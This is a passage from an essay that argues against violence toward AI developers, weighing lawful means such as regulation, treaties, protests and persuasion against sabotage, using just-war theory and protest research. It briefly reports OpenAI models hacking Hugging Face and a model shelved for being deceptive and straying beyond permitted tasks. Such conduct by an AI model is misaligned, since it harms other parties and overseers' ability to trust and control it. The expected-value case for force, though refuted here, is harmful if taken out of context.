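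Antitrust law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to sell people less for more money, and an agreement to delay better products could look like that. Whatever the courts decide, the lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise each other. This is a problem for campaigners who mainly demand that each company pause if the others do. But if a government ordered every company to pause, the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

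### Campaigning

In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, but the laboratories did not pause. Later that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Public statements have helped to make extinction a respectable subject, which matters to anyone lobbying a legislator, but a company gives up very little by signing one.

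No major government has ordered the halt that PauseAI and similar groups want. It is hard to tell how much these groups contributed to the weaker laws in California, New York and Illinois, because many other people also lobbied.

Criticism from a campaigner seems to have changed at least one proposal. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recalls being asked about a proposed national ban on new data centres until there were sensible regulations. He replied that a superintelligence in another country could kill people just as easily. The bill's supporters later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. Yudkowsky thinks it plausible that his words had some effect, and was surprised by how sensible politicians could be. The change made the proposal much better suited to the danger he describes, though that does not mean it will pass.

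Local opposition to data centres has had larger material effects. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition in the United States, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Its next report estimated that $98 billion of projects were blocked or delayed in roughly the next three months.

The figures may overstate how much construction was prevented, because delayed projects may still go ahead, and a company that can't build in one county may build in the next. Many opponents are worried about electricity prices, water or noise and have no view about extinction. Yudkowsky also argues that land is plentiful and that AI development is limited by a shortage of chips. If he is right, residents who defeat a data centre may protect their own town without making anyone safer from AI. But they show that ordinary people can stop very expensive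 projects by turning up at planning meetings.

### Agreements between countries

An international agreement could cover the countries that national laws don't reach. It could also remove the most common argument against slowing down, that a rival country would get ahead.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, has published a draft treaty. As he summarises it, the treaty would gather the expensive specialised chips needed for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. Yudkowsky compares this with the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on many of those agreements, although they hated each other, because neither government expected to do well out of a nuclear war.

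The comparison is encouraging up to a point. Those governments had seen what nuclear weapons do, while many officials today doubt that AI could kill everyone, and a country that gave up advanced AI would lose large economic and medical benefits along with the danger. A treaty would also need inspectors who could tell whether a country was complying. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

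The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have at least begun to discuss AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke afterwards of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

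None of this limits what a company in either country may build. A channel for incidents could be useful in an emergency, and treaties usually begin with meetings that produce little. So far, diplomacy probably hasn't reduced the risk of catastrophe, but people who want a treaty can now ask both governments to add something to an existing negotiation.

### Persuading the companies

The people who run an AI company can stop a dangerous project without waiting for a law, so persuading them could be the quickest lawful means. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI held back its own models several times.

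In August, OpenAI tested its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks after some of its models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI learned of the hack a week after it happened. Astra was on sale by early September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so these precautions delayed the company by a matter of weeks.

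Later that month, OpenAI went further and shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. These problems are much closer than hacking to the loss of control that some people fear. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

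The reports attribute this to OpenAI's own tests and don't mention campaigners, so they don't show that people urging AI companies to be careful brought it about. OpenAI may also have had other reasons. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a model that deceives its users would be an embarrassing product. It had recently had to explain the Hugging Face hack, and it had seen the government withdraw a competitor's models in June.

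Outsiders may have had an indirect influence. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Researchers worried about AI risk argued for years that models should be tested this way, and some of them now work at the companies. Without their arguments, OpenAI might have had no such standard for GPT-6.1 Astra to fail. This seems likely but is hard to prove. The episode is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release for safety, but much weaker evidence that a member of the public can get it to do so.

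Companies also respond differently to the same arguments. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), when OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some of its work, Anthropic had just insisted that it didn't need to slow down because its safeguards were good enough. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and its managers can end the pause at any time.

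### How much this amounts to

A sceptic can fairly say that nobody has passed a law halting frontier development. SB 53 allows a company to build almost anything if it publishes a framework and reports what goes wrong. The June order is formally voluntary, OpenAI restrained itself by choice, and the US–China talks have produced few written commitments. The American government did use compulsion, but over hacking, and it relented after 18 days. Someone who thinks that only a worldwide halt would prevent extinction could accept every fact in this section and conclude that lawful means have achieved almost nothing that matters.

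That is a serious complaint about how strong these means are, but it doesn't show that they are closed. Whether they are likely enough to succeed, or fast enough, is a separate question. After legislators in one state rejected independent audits, legislators in another approved them. The federal government turned out to have a power over AI models that it had never used before, and senators are discussing how to put such a power into law. Anyone in the United States who wants stricter rules can still lobby legislators, support a lawsuit, join a march or object to a data centre.

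The evidence of actual effects is strongest for regulation, which has forced disclosure and, once, the withdrawal of two models, and for local campaigns, which have stopped or delayed construction. Lawsuits have won settlements for individual families but have not yet made any developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe. Persuasion may have contributed to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. Diplomacy is open but has so far produced mainly discussion.

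## What if the lawful means will probably fail?

A woman whose attacker is about to kill her could plead with him, but if pleading almost never works, nobody thinks she must do that instead of fighting back. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can say the same about lawsuits and marches. No major government has ordered a halt to frontier development, and he may doubt that any will in time. If he thinks catastrophe is otherwise certain and gives lawful means a 1 per cent chance of preventing it, then by his estimate relying on them means accepting a 99 per cent chance that everyone dies, for the sake of the people causing the danger. He concludes that lawful means with so little chance of success are not a real alternative to force.

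The objector is right that a defender need not choose a milder means just because it might work. The definition in Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* already allows for this, because it compares the extra protection from a harsher option with the extra harm. But the objector leaves out how well force would protect anyone, which is half of that comparison.

### Last resort in war

Philosophers of war have long argued about the same problem. The requirement of last resort is that a state try peaceful options, or reasonably rule them out, before it uses force, and philosophers disagree about how easily a state may rule an option out.

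The strict reading requires a state to try every peaceful option first. The philosopher Michael Walzer objected that this would make war morally impossible, because "There is always something else to do." A government could always hold one more conference or give sanctions another month. Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, agrees, and adds that trying options with almost no chance of success can lead to deaths. Sanctions against the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad, for example, were unlikely to end the civil war by themselves in the short or medium term. Another version of the requirement permits war only if peaceful options have no chance at all, which hardly any government could prove.

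Lawful means make force unnecessary only if they are good enough in comparison with force. It isn't enough that some lawful means remain, because there will always be another legislator to write to. By that standard, people living under a murderous dictator could never be justified in using force against him. An argument that relied only on the fact that some lawful means remain would repeat the mistake Walzer describes.

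A weaker reading requires a state to try only the peaceful options that have a reasonable chance of success, and only for a reasonable time. This reading seems much more sensible, and it satisfies the objector because it lets a state rule out a hopeless option without trying it.

Aloyo rejects even this reading because it ignores how much harm the peaceful options do. Suppose war and sanctions are equally likely to achieve a just aim, but the sanctions would kill twice as many innocent people. A rule that always puts peaceful options first would require the sanctions. Aloyo also imagines negotiations that have a reasonable chance of ending the Rwandan genocide, but only after two more weeks of killing. If an armed intervention would lead to half as many deaths, it would be better not to wait. Aloyo would drop the last-resort requirement and ask which policy, among those with a reasonable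 chance of success, is likely to severely harm the fewest innocent people.

This removes any automatic preference for peaceful means, but it does very little to help someone who favours force against AI developers. Sanctions can deprive people of food and medicine, but a lawsuit or a treaty negotiation rarely kills anyone, so the main danger of lawful means is that they might fail to prevent harm. In the Rwandan example, intervention is better because it would save people who would die if others only negotiated. Someone who favours force against developers would need evidence that it would likewise save lives that would be lost if people used only lawful means.

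Some philosophers keep last resort but treat it as a comparison between means. *Last Resort and Proportionality*, a chapter on the ethics of war, defines it as the requirement that military action be the least evil means of resistance. The philosopher Uniacke, replying to Steinhoff, argues that we should ask whether any force is needed before asking how much, and keep both questions separate from proportionality. Judging whether a means is reliable enough is mostly a matter of predicting what will happen if someone uses it, while judging whether the harm is proportionate means deciding what matters more.

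In one of Uniacke's examples, children are suffering from the heat in a locked car. A passer-by could try to smash the window with a screwdriver or with someone else's valuable antique war club. Time is short and the screwdriver may not break toughened glass, so using the club can be necessary. If the passer-by also has a brick that would work just as well, damaging the club is unnecessary.

The passer-by is justified in using the club because it will probably break the glass. If the club were also too soft to crack the window, the screwdriver's weakness would be no reason to ruin the club. Likewise, even if regulation is as weak as the screwdriver, that doesn't justify using force that would probably fail too.

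### Comparing whole courses of action

The useful comparison is between everything people could do lawfully in the time available and the same campaign with violence added. People who call lawful means hopeless often judge them one at a time, but any single act, whether a march, a bill or an assault, will almost certainly not prevent an AI catastrophe.

Lawful means can help one another. Documents disclosed in a lawsuit may persuade a legislator, and a law that makes companies report incidents may give diplomats evidence for a treaty. Campaigners can also try again. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. Ten independent attempts would then have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The true figure would be lower because real attempts are not independent, and a government's fear of falling behind a rival could defeat all ten. Still, the whole campaign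 could have a better than 5 per cent chance.

Lawful means also leave later choices open. A campaigner who loses a vote can change her argument or her allies, and if she turns out to be wrong about the danger, she has usually done little harm, whereas a killing can't be undone. This advantage of lawful means shrinks as time runs out, because the freedom to choose later is worth little to someone who may not live to use it.

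Violence can damage the campaign it is supposed to help. Legislators may not want to appear to give in to it, and people who would have joined a march may stay home. How often this happens is an empirical question, but even a small effect can outweigh what violence achieves directly.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lawful means have a 20 per cent chance of averting the catastrophe. An act of violence would directly add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of averting it, but would also cut the chance that lawful means succeed from 20 to 19 per cent. The total would fall from 20 to 19.1 per cent. Violence would raise the total only if it cut the chance that lawful means succeed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

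The loss is large only because the lawful campaign had a fair chance to begin with. If its chance were 1 per cent, cutting it by a twentieth would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points. Violence that added 0.1 points would then raise the total chance slightly, so in this version of the example, pessimism about the campaign does seem to support using force.

However, this version assumes that violence would achieve just as much in a world where lawful means are hopeless, which is unlikely. People despair of lawful means because companies compete, governments distrust one another, and work that stops in one country can start in another. Those facts would make violence less effective too. If governments were so determined to build powerful AI that no evidence could change their minds, an attack by a private person probably would not change them either. If the same facts reduced the direct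 benefit of violence to 0.01 points, violence would lower the total even for the pessimist.

Evidence that lawful means will fail is not evidence that violence will work, just as a patient whose doctors have run out of treatments has no more reason than before to trust a quack. A lawful means with a 1 per cent chance of success may still be the best one available, and in that case anyone who wants to prevent the catastrophe should put their effort into it.

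### When any gain seems worth the harm

The objector could accept all this and still argue that even if violence would almost certainly fail, it might help a little. Raising everyone's chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points would save four million of the world's eight billion people in expectation, without counting anyone born later. Most people would accept that it could be right to kill one person to save four million. If so, it is hard to see why a tiny gain in everyone's safety wouldn't justify almost any harm to the people endangering them.

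This is the hardest objection to the argument from lawful means, because pointing out that violence is unlikely to work doesn't answer it.

The argument assumes that violence would help. Multiplying by the number of lives at stake makes a tiny loss enormous as well as a tiny gain. In the example where violence lowered the total by 0.9 points, the expected loss was 72 million lives. The size of the stakes therefore gives no reason for violence to a person who can't tell whether it would help or hurt, and if it would hurt, the stakes are a reason against it. This reply would fail against someone who had good evidence that an act of violence would make the catastrophe less likely.

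Nobody is likely to have such evidence for an effect of 0.05 points. Informed people's estimates of the risk of extinction differ by tens of percentage points, so it is very hard to believe that anyone knows one act's effect on that risk to within a fraction of a point. If someone estimates the gain from violence at 0.05 points, and his errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the chance that violence would help is only about 52 per cent.

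He could answer that 52 per cent is still better than 50, and that we have to act on our best estimate even when it is uncertain. That is right as long as the estimate is unbiased. But he reached this one by subtracting one guess from another. Fear and anger are likely to bias his guesses, and a slight bias in either one could make a loss look like a gain.

Someone who believes that advanced AI will soon cure most diseases could use the same arithmetic to conclude that campaigners who delay it by a day cause thousands of deaths, and that force against them is justified. If tiny estimated gains were enough to permit violence, the most confident people on each side would be permitted to attack the other. The reply from imprecision also depends on facts, specifically how badly people predict the effects of political violence, but those facts will probably not change soon.

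Another reply does not depend on predictions about AI. Suppose that killing a healthy man for medical research would raise by one in a million the chance of preventing a plague that would kill a billion people. In expectation, killing him would save a thousand lives. Hardly anyone thinks the researchers may kill him, and I doubt that many would change their minds if the plague threatened eight billion. When people accept killing one to save millions, they are usually imagining that the killing would save them. A killing that almost certainly prevents nothing is very hard to justify as the lesser evil.

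Most moral theories that recognise rights have limits of this kind. Lazar observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that most philosophers who hold such theories don't decide whether force is necessary just by adding up harms. They also consider, for example, whether someone intends a harm or merely foresees it. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka likewise treats just war theory as taking consequences seriously without making everything depend on them.

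In the English case of Dudley and Stephens (1884), which Uniacke discusses, two shipwrecked sailors killed the cabin boy for food, to keep themselves and another man alive. The jury accepted that the sailors would otherwise have died before anyone rescued them. The court still rejected their claim that the killing was the lesser evil, even though the killing had done far more to save lives than a 0.05-point gamble would.

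The cabin boy had endangered no one, but we assume that AI developers bear some responsibility for the danger. This reply therefore protects them less than it protects their families or passers-by. It still protects them considerably, because being responsible for part of a risk doesn't obviously make a person liable to be killed for a benefit that will almost certainly never arrive. A strict consequentialist, who thinks only outcomes matter, will reject the reply entirely and has to rely on the facts. Everyone else has a reason to refuse even when they can't find the mistake in somebody's calculation. Whether unlikely but extreme harms can make severe force proportionate is a separate question.

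### Who may judge that lawful means have failed?

A person may defend his own life even when he is unlikely to succeed, but many philosophers think that a state needs a reasonable prospect of success before it goes to war. *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014) defends this difference, partly on the basis of assumptions about political authority. Someone who used force to save humanity from AI would be more like the state than like the person defending his life, because he would be risking everyone else's safety as well as his own. He would also have decided, without anyone's authorization, that the risk was worth taking.

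Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why such decisions tend to go wrong even when everyone means well. Suppose many people could each take an action that affects everybody, and each decides alone whether it would do more good than harm. Their estimates will vary, and the action happens if even one person overestimates its value enough, so people will take harmful actions too often. For example, in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

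If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be beneficial, and they judge independently, the probability that at least one of them makes the mistake is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that violence against AI developers would make things worse, and that 1,000 people are considering it, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of recognising that it would. If their judgments are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them gets it wrong. With 5,000 people, the chance is over 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the judgments would not really be independent, because the people who worry most about AI read many of the same writers. That makes at least one mistake less likely than the calculation implies, but it also means that one bad argument could mislead many people at once.

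Because of the curse, a person should also distrust his own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to an auction, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth, so sensible bidders bid less. Someone who concludes that violence would help should ask how likely he is to be right when nearly everyone else with the same information has concluded that it wouldn't. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so if he estimates that the benefit is above zero. When four people could each act, each should do so only if his estimate exceeds zero by a full standard deviation of the usual error. An estimated gain of 0.05 points with an error of one point would be far below that threshold.

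"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that when several people could each take the same action alone, each should become less willing to do so. If discussion doesn't settle their disagreement, the paper suggests they "comply in action, defy in thought." A person may go on believing and arguing that lawful means are hopeless, but he should leave the decision to act to a shared procedure, such as the law or a vote. The paper acknowledges that existing institutions can be biased, and that when each country follows only its own laws, the most reckless country may decide for the rest.

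The unilateralist's curse may also apply to AI companies. If several could build a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to build it first. That is a reason not to let each developer decide for itself how much risk to impose on everyone. The remedy is a decision that binds all of them, such as a law or a treaty. Violence by one frightened person would only add another unilateral decision that could also be mistaken.

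The obvious objection to the principle is that people who defied everyone around them have sometimes done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the wider public might have voted for the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, among others, and argues that a general rule of conformity would hold back progress.

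That is a fair criticism of the general rule, and I think it would be wrong to apply the rule strictly to whistleblowers. A reader of the essay suggested a better one: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." But the examples of Ellsberg, Schindler and Tubman don't support killing people because of a disputed forecast while courts and legislatures are open. Ellsberg gave the public information and let them decide what to do. Schindler and Tubman rescued people from governments and laws that denied them any protection.

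### Sabotage in the climate debate

Climate activists have had a similar argument about damaging property. Andreas Malm's book *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* defends such damage partly by appeal to history. As *What to do about climate change (3)* (2022) summarises the argument, the movements against slavery and apartheid and for women's political rights all tried peaceful means first. They later turned to violence against property, while trying to avoid hurting people, and this violence made their moderate members' demands more acceptable to mainstream politicians. If Malm is right, illegal damage can sometimes strengthen a lawful campaign, contrary to the assumption in the example with the 0.9-point loss.

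In *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, Arridge (2023) argues for sabotage as a form of defence of others. Some companies knowingly and wrongly cause enormous emissions, so they are liable to defensive harm that is effective and proportionate, and damage to their property can be such a harm. Arridge concludes only that there is a moral reason in favour of such sabotage, which other considerations, such as danger to bystanders, could outweigh.

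Arridge sees that the necessity condition might block the argument, since peaceful protest and gradual reform might stop the companies with less harm. So Arridge replaces it with a weaker "efficacy condition", which requires defensive harm to be effective but not to be the least harmful option. Arridge supports this with a case in which a victim could stop an attacker either by hitting him hard or by tickling his cheek with a feather, because he is extremely ticklish. The victim could hardly be expected to know this, and the tickling might not work, so she may hit him.

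Surely she may, but this is a problem only for a crude necessity condition that ignores evidence and chances of success. If we judge necessity by the defender's evidence, the feather wasn't a serious alternative. Peaceful campaigning is different, because everyone knows about it and it has sometimes worked. Arridge therefore hasn't shown that defenders of sabotage can avoid comparing it with lawful means. Arridge also appeals to the stakes, asking how damage to a pipeline could be disproportionate when so many future people are in danger, but accepts that whether sabotage works is an empirical question. As with the tiny gain in safety, the stakes can't justify the damage unless it helps protect those people.

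In *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, Manson (2024) also thinks sabotage can be a form of defence, but keeps the necessity condition. In a democracy, activists should ideally exhaust lawful means and then civil disobedience before considering sabotage. An imminent threat might leave no time for this, but companies plan many destructive projects years ahead. Manson also requires a reasonable chance of success, because "Futile defense is no defense at all". The justification must also appeal to values other citizens can't reasonably reject, such as basic human rights.

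Manson is much stricter about harming people. Environmental threats to life nearly always come through some object, so damaging property is nearly always a milder option, and violence against a person would almost never be necessary. Manson also thinks killing would be disproportionate. If no argument could distinguish damaging property from attacking people, Manson would stop defending sabotage.

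Even philosophers who defend sabotage can use the necessity condition to rule out violence against people. The condition permits property damage more readily than violence because property damage usually does less harm. But sabotage must still be justified over lawful means and over illegal protest that damages nothing.

In *Should Environmental Activists Sabotage Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?*, Malm calls sabotage a form of self-defence, while Daniel Sherrell argues that it would make the climate movement less able to bring about change. Verso's *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?* objects that Malm mainly explains why activists should escalate, which is easy to do when the threat is so large. Someone who infers the need for force from the danger of AI alone makes the same mistake.

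Manson also worries about public backlash, but warns against letting it decide every case. Many activists people now admire were unpopular in their own time, and a movement that avoided all disapproval would never change anything. That is a good reason not to abandon a lawful protest because it is unpopular, but a weaker defence of an illegal act that would mainly make other people's lawful work harder.

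Monbiot (2023), in *Careful Now*, objects to urging other people to do what you would not do yourself. That is a reasonable complaint against anyone who tells an anxious audience that only force can stop AI but leaves others to use it and risk prison. It doesn't show that sabotage is wrong, since people can be right to recommend something they are too afraid to do.

The case for sabotage is also weaker for AI than for the climate. Each tonne of carbon dioxide makes warming slightly worse, so permanently preventing some emissions would do some good even if nobody else acted. If the danger from AI is that any one of several developers might build a system nobody can control, delaying one of them may not make anyone safer. Almost everyone already agrees that human extinction would be terrible, but people disagree about whether AI is likely to cause it and what would prevent it, and an appeal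 to shared values can't settle those questions.

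## Does violence work better than lawful means?

Private force against AI developers can be necessary only if it would reduce the danger, and we can't determine whether it would by inventing numbers. Researchers have studied more than a century of rebellions, terrorist campaigns, riots and marches to find out which methods succeed. Nearly all of this research concerns groups that want a government to change a policy or give up power, so it is weaker evidence about a lone attacker who wants companies to stop building AI.

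### Campaigns against governments

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth used to suspect that only violence had ever brought about major political change. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), a workshop led Chenoweth to test the idea with a colleague, Maria Stephan. They collected data on 323 campaigns to overthrow a government or free a territory between 1900 and 2006. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* that 53 per cent of major nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones.

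Their explanation is largely that nonviolent movements attract more participants and more defectors from the government. Many people who would never join an armed group will take part in a strike or boycott. A government can easily justify shooting at armed rebels, but if it shoots unarmed protesters, its own supporters may turn against it. Soldiers and officials are also more willing to change sides when the movement isn't trying to kill them.

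*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns, of which 565 had ended by 2019. Chenoweth classed a campaign as successful if it brought down the government or won independence within a year of its peak.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
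| Success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Both violent and nonviolent campaigns have become less successful, but the success rate of violent campaigns has fallen further. Chenoweth attributes the nonviolent decline mainly to changes in the movements themselves. The average nonviolent campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3 per cent since 2010. Recent movements also rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. Some governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before the movements have broad support, presumably because they expect the violence to help the government.

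Critics have questioned how the researchers sorted the campaigns. A campaign counts as nonviolent if people relied "overwhelmingly" on nonviolent methods, so a campaign with some rioting could qualify, and the rioting might have helped it succeed. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021) accepts that the researcher Alexei Anisin has raised useful questions about the dataset. *Violence, What is It Good for?* (Onursal, Hobbs and Wright, 2023) argues that repeated waves of violent protest can wear down a government's resources and will to hold out.

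Selection is another problem, since people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has already failed or the government is especially brutal. Violent campaigns would then fail more often because their task was harder. Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns still do much better after accounting for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. These controls address part of the problem, but no dataset records every factor that makes a campaign likely to fail.

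These figures don't directly compare violence with lawful means, because Stephan and Chenoweth distinguish nonviolent struggle from lobbying, electioneering and legislating, and many of the protests they count were illegal. But this doesn't help someone who favours violence, because they must rule out peaceful law-breaking as well as lawful means. A bigger difficulty is that the dataset contains only campaigns, which are repeated, organised actions by a group. A lone attacker can't call a mass of supporters out on strike or use an army to wear down a government.

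### Terrorism

Violence by a few people against AI developers would be more like terrorism than civil war. In 2006 the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. They had achieved only 7 per cent of their 42 policy objectives. Groups that attacked civilians also ended up with less public support than those that attacked only soldiers or police.

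One explanation is that people infer what a group wants from what it does. If it kills civilians, they conclude that it wants to destroy their society, and they see no point in offering it concessions. Someone who attacked people to make AI safer would have the same trouble convincing the public that safety was the aim.

The 7 per cent figure doesn't settle whether violence works better than lawful means. Many of these groups wanted things that almost no government would grant, such as the end of a state, and peaceful campaigners might have failed to get them too. According to Stephan and Chenoweth, Abrahms himself concluded that groups choose terrorism because it still works better than nonviolent resistance. Stephan and Chenoweth's own results suggest the opposite, but they didn't compare terrorism with nonviolence directly. The studies don't prove that terrorism always fails, but its record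 is very poor.

### Riots, marches and voters

People who want laws on AI need the support of voters and legislators, so research on protest in a democracy is more relevant than research on revolutions. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent.

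It is hard to know whether protests change votes or happen where opinions are already changing. To separate the two, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots broke out in many cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people indoors but shouldn't otherwise affect how they vote months later, so comparing wet and dry places is a little like running an experiment. Wasow then simulated that year's election 10,000 times without 137 of the violent protests. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, won about 75 per cent of the simulations, although Richard Nixon won the real election.

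Wasow also found support for the common claim that violence gets attention. When protesters were violent, the New York Times published more and longer articles and placed them closer to the front page, even after Wasow controlled for police violence. But newspapers then wrote about riots and disorder, whereas they tended to write about civil rights when the protesters were peaceful and the police attacked them. Publicity about a crime could be worse than no publicity for someone who wants the public to think about the dangers of AI.

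*Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025) reviews the strongest studies of this kind. Dickens disclosed a donation to PauseAI US and a hope of finding that protests work. Dickens rated Wasow's evidence on violence as medium quality and the evidence on nonviolence as low, because only the evidence on violence used rainfall. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests was weaker, because rain in the weeks before the protests began also seemed to predict the election result, so something other than the protests may explain the study's findings.

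The better studies, which cover the Tea Party protests, the Women's March and the first Earth Day, suggest that large peaceful protests win support. On average, the protests raised the vote share for a cause, or public support for it, by about 1.6 percentage points. When Dickens added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one, to allow for unpublished failures, the average fell to 0.8 points and was barely statistically significant. The protests were all large, nationwide and American, so the result may not hold for a small march about AI.

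There is also good evidence that violence sometimes gets people part of what they want. Wasow reports that Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot mobilised some voters and increased support for certain education ballot measures. Other researchers have linked the riots of the 1960s to higher welfare spending, though some found no effect and others found higher police spending. So it would be wrong to tell a person considering violence that it never changes policy.

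But more than 50 people died in the Los Angeles riot, and a necessity judgement has to count those deaths as well as the votes. The riot also showed that a large community was furious about how the police and courts treated it, which gave politicians and voters a reason to respond. A single attack on an AI company might show only that one person was furious. Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying findings from the riots of the 1960s to the present, because racial politics have changed and the destruction was much greater then. Applying them to AI is an even bigger step. The same caution applies to Wasow's results as to those that favour violence.

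### Does violence help the moderates?

If Andreas Malm's argument about sabotage is right, violence might help even if the public hates it, by making peaceful campaigners look reasonable. Psychologists have tested both parts of this idea. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg gave 800 people a scenario based on clashes involving white nationalists. Violence made a protest group seem less reasonable, which reduced support for it and increased support for its opponents. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff later ran six experiments on actions such as blocking roads and vandalising property. People supported a movement less when its members did these things, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less.

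However, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg published results in 2022 that favour Malm. In two experiments, people gave a moderate group more support when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. The moderates seemed less extreme by contrast.

This is probably the best experimental evidence that violence can help a peaceful campaign. But it measures what people say soon after reading a short description, not how they vote or what legislators do. The contrast also depends on people seeing the moderates as separate from the radicals, which opponents of a movement will try to prevent. PeaceWorker's *People Are in the Streets Protesting Donald Trump* argues from the historical record that successful campaigns with a violent fringe usually succeed despite it.

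Even if a radical fringe helps, it need not hurt anyone, because a peaceful blockade might also make lawful campaigners look moderate. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) describes a study in which disruptive climate protests made more people concerned about the climate and made no section of the population less concerned. The fund finances disruptive protesters, so it has an interest in that result. But if the result is right, it is a reason to prefer disruption to violence.

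### What Yudkowsky's readers made of the evidence

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky writes that the statistics favour nonviolent movements, especially in countries with functioning police. Several readers asked to see the statistics. One who had reviewed the research was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 per cent confident that violent ones don't, but only 40 per cent confident that violent ones backfire. This reader knew of no decent direct evidence on whether a movement does better with some violence than with none.

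Another reader distrusted the whole field, arguing that nobody wants to write or approve a paper showing that violence works. That is too strong, since respected journals have published such papers, including the Los Angeles study, but the suspicion has some basis. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* admits to leaving out the best case for violence, for fear that people would quote it out of context. A reader of that essay added that people who favour terrorism are unlikely to come forward to correct mistakes in arguments against it.

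Readers also pointed out that successful violent movements tend to hide or excuse their violence afterwards, so historians may undercount them. The American revolutionaries used violence and won. Others answered that Yudkowsky had limited his claim to states with functioning police, which excludes most old revolutions. They also noted that many recent civil wars began when governments fired on peaceful protesters.

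The sceptics are right that the evidence is weaker than Yudkowsky's sentence implies, and nobody should be certain that an attack would damage the campaign for AI regulation. But anyone who wants to justify force needs evidence that it would help, not just doubts about whether it would backfire.

### If everyone can be replaced

Yudkowsky's main argument, which doesn't rely on those statistics, is that private violence could not prevent an AI catastrophe even if the public didn't mind it, because no single person or company is essential to building superhuman AI. If the head of a laboratory tried to close it, the owners would appoint someone else. If a researcher who was about to make a discovery died in an accident, another would make it a few months later. He thinks only a ban that held everywhere would be enough.

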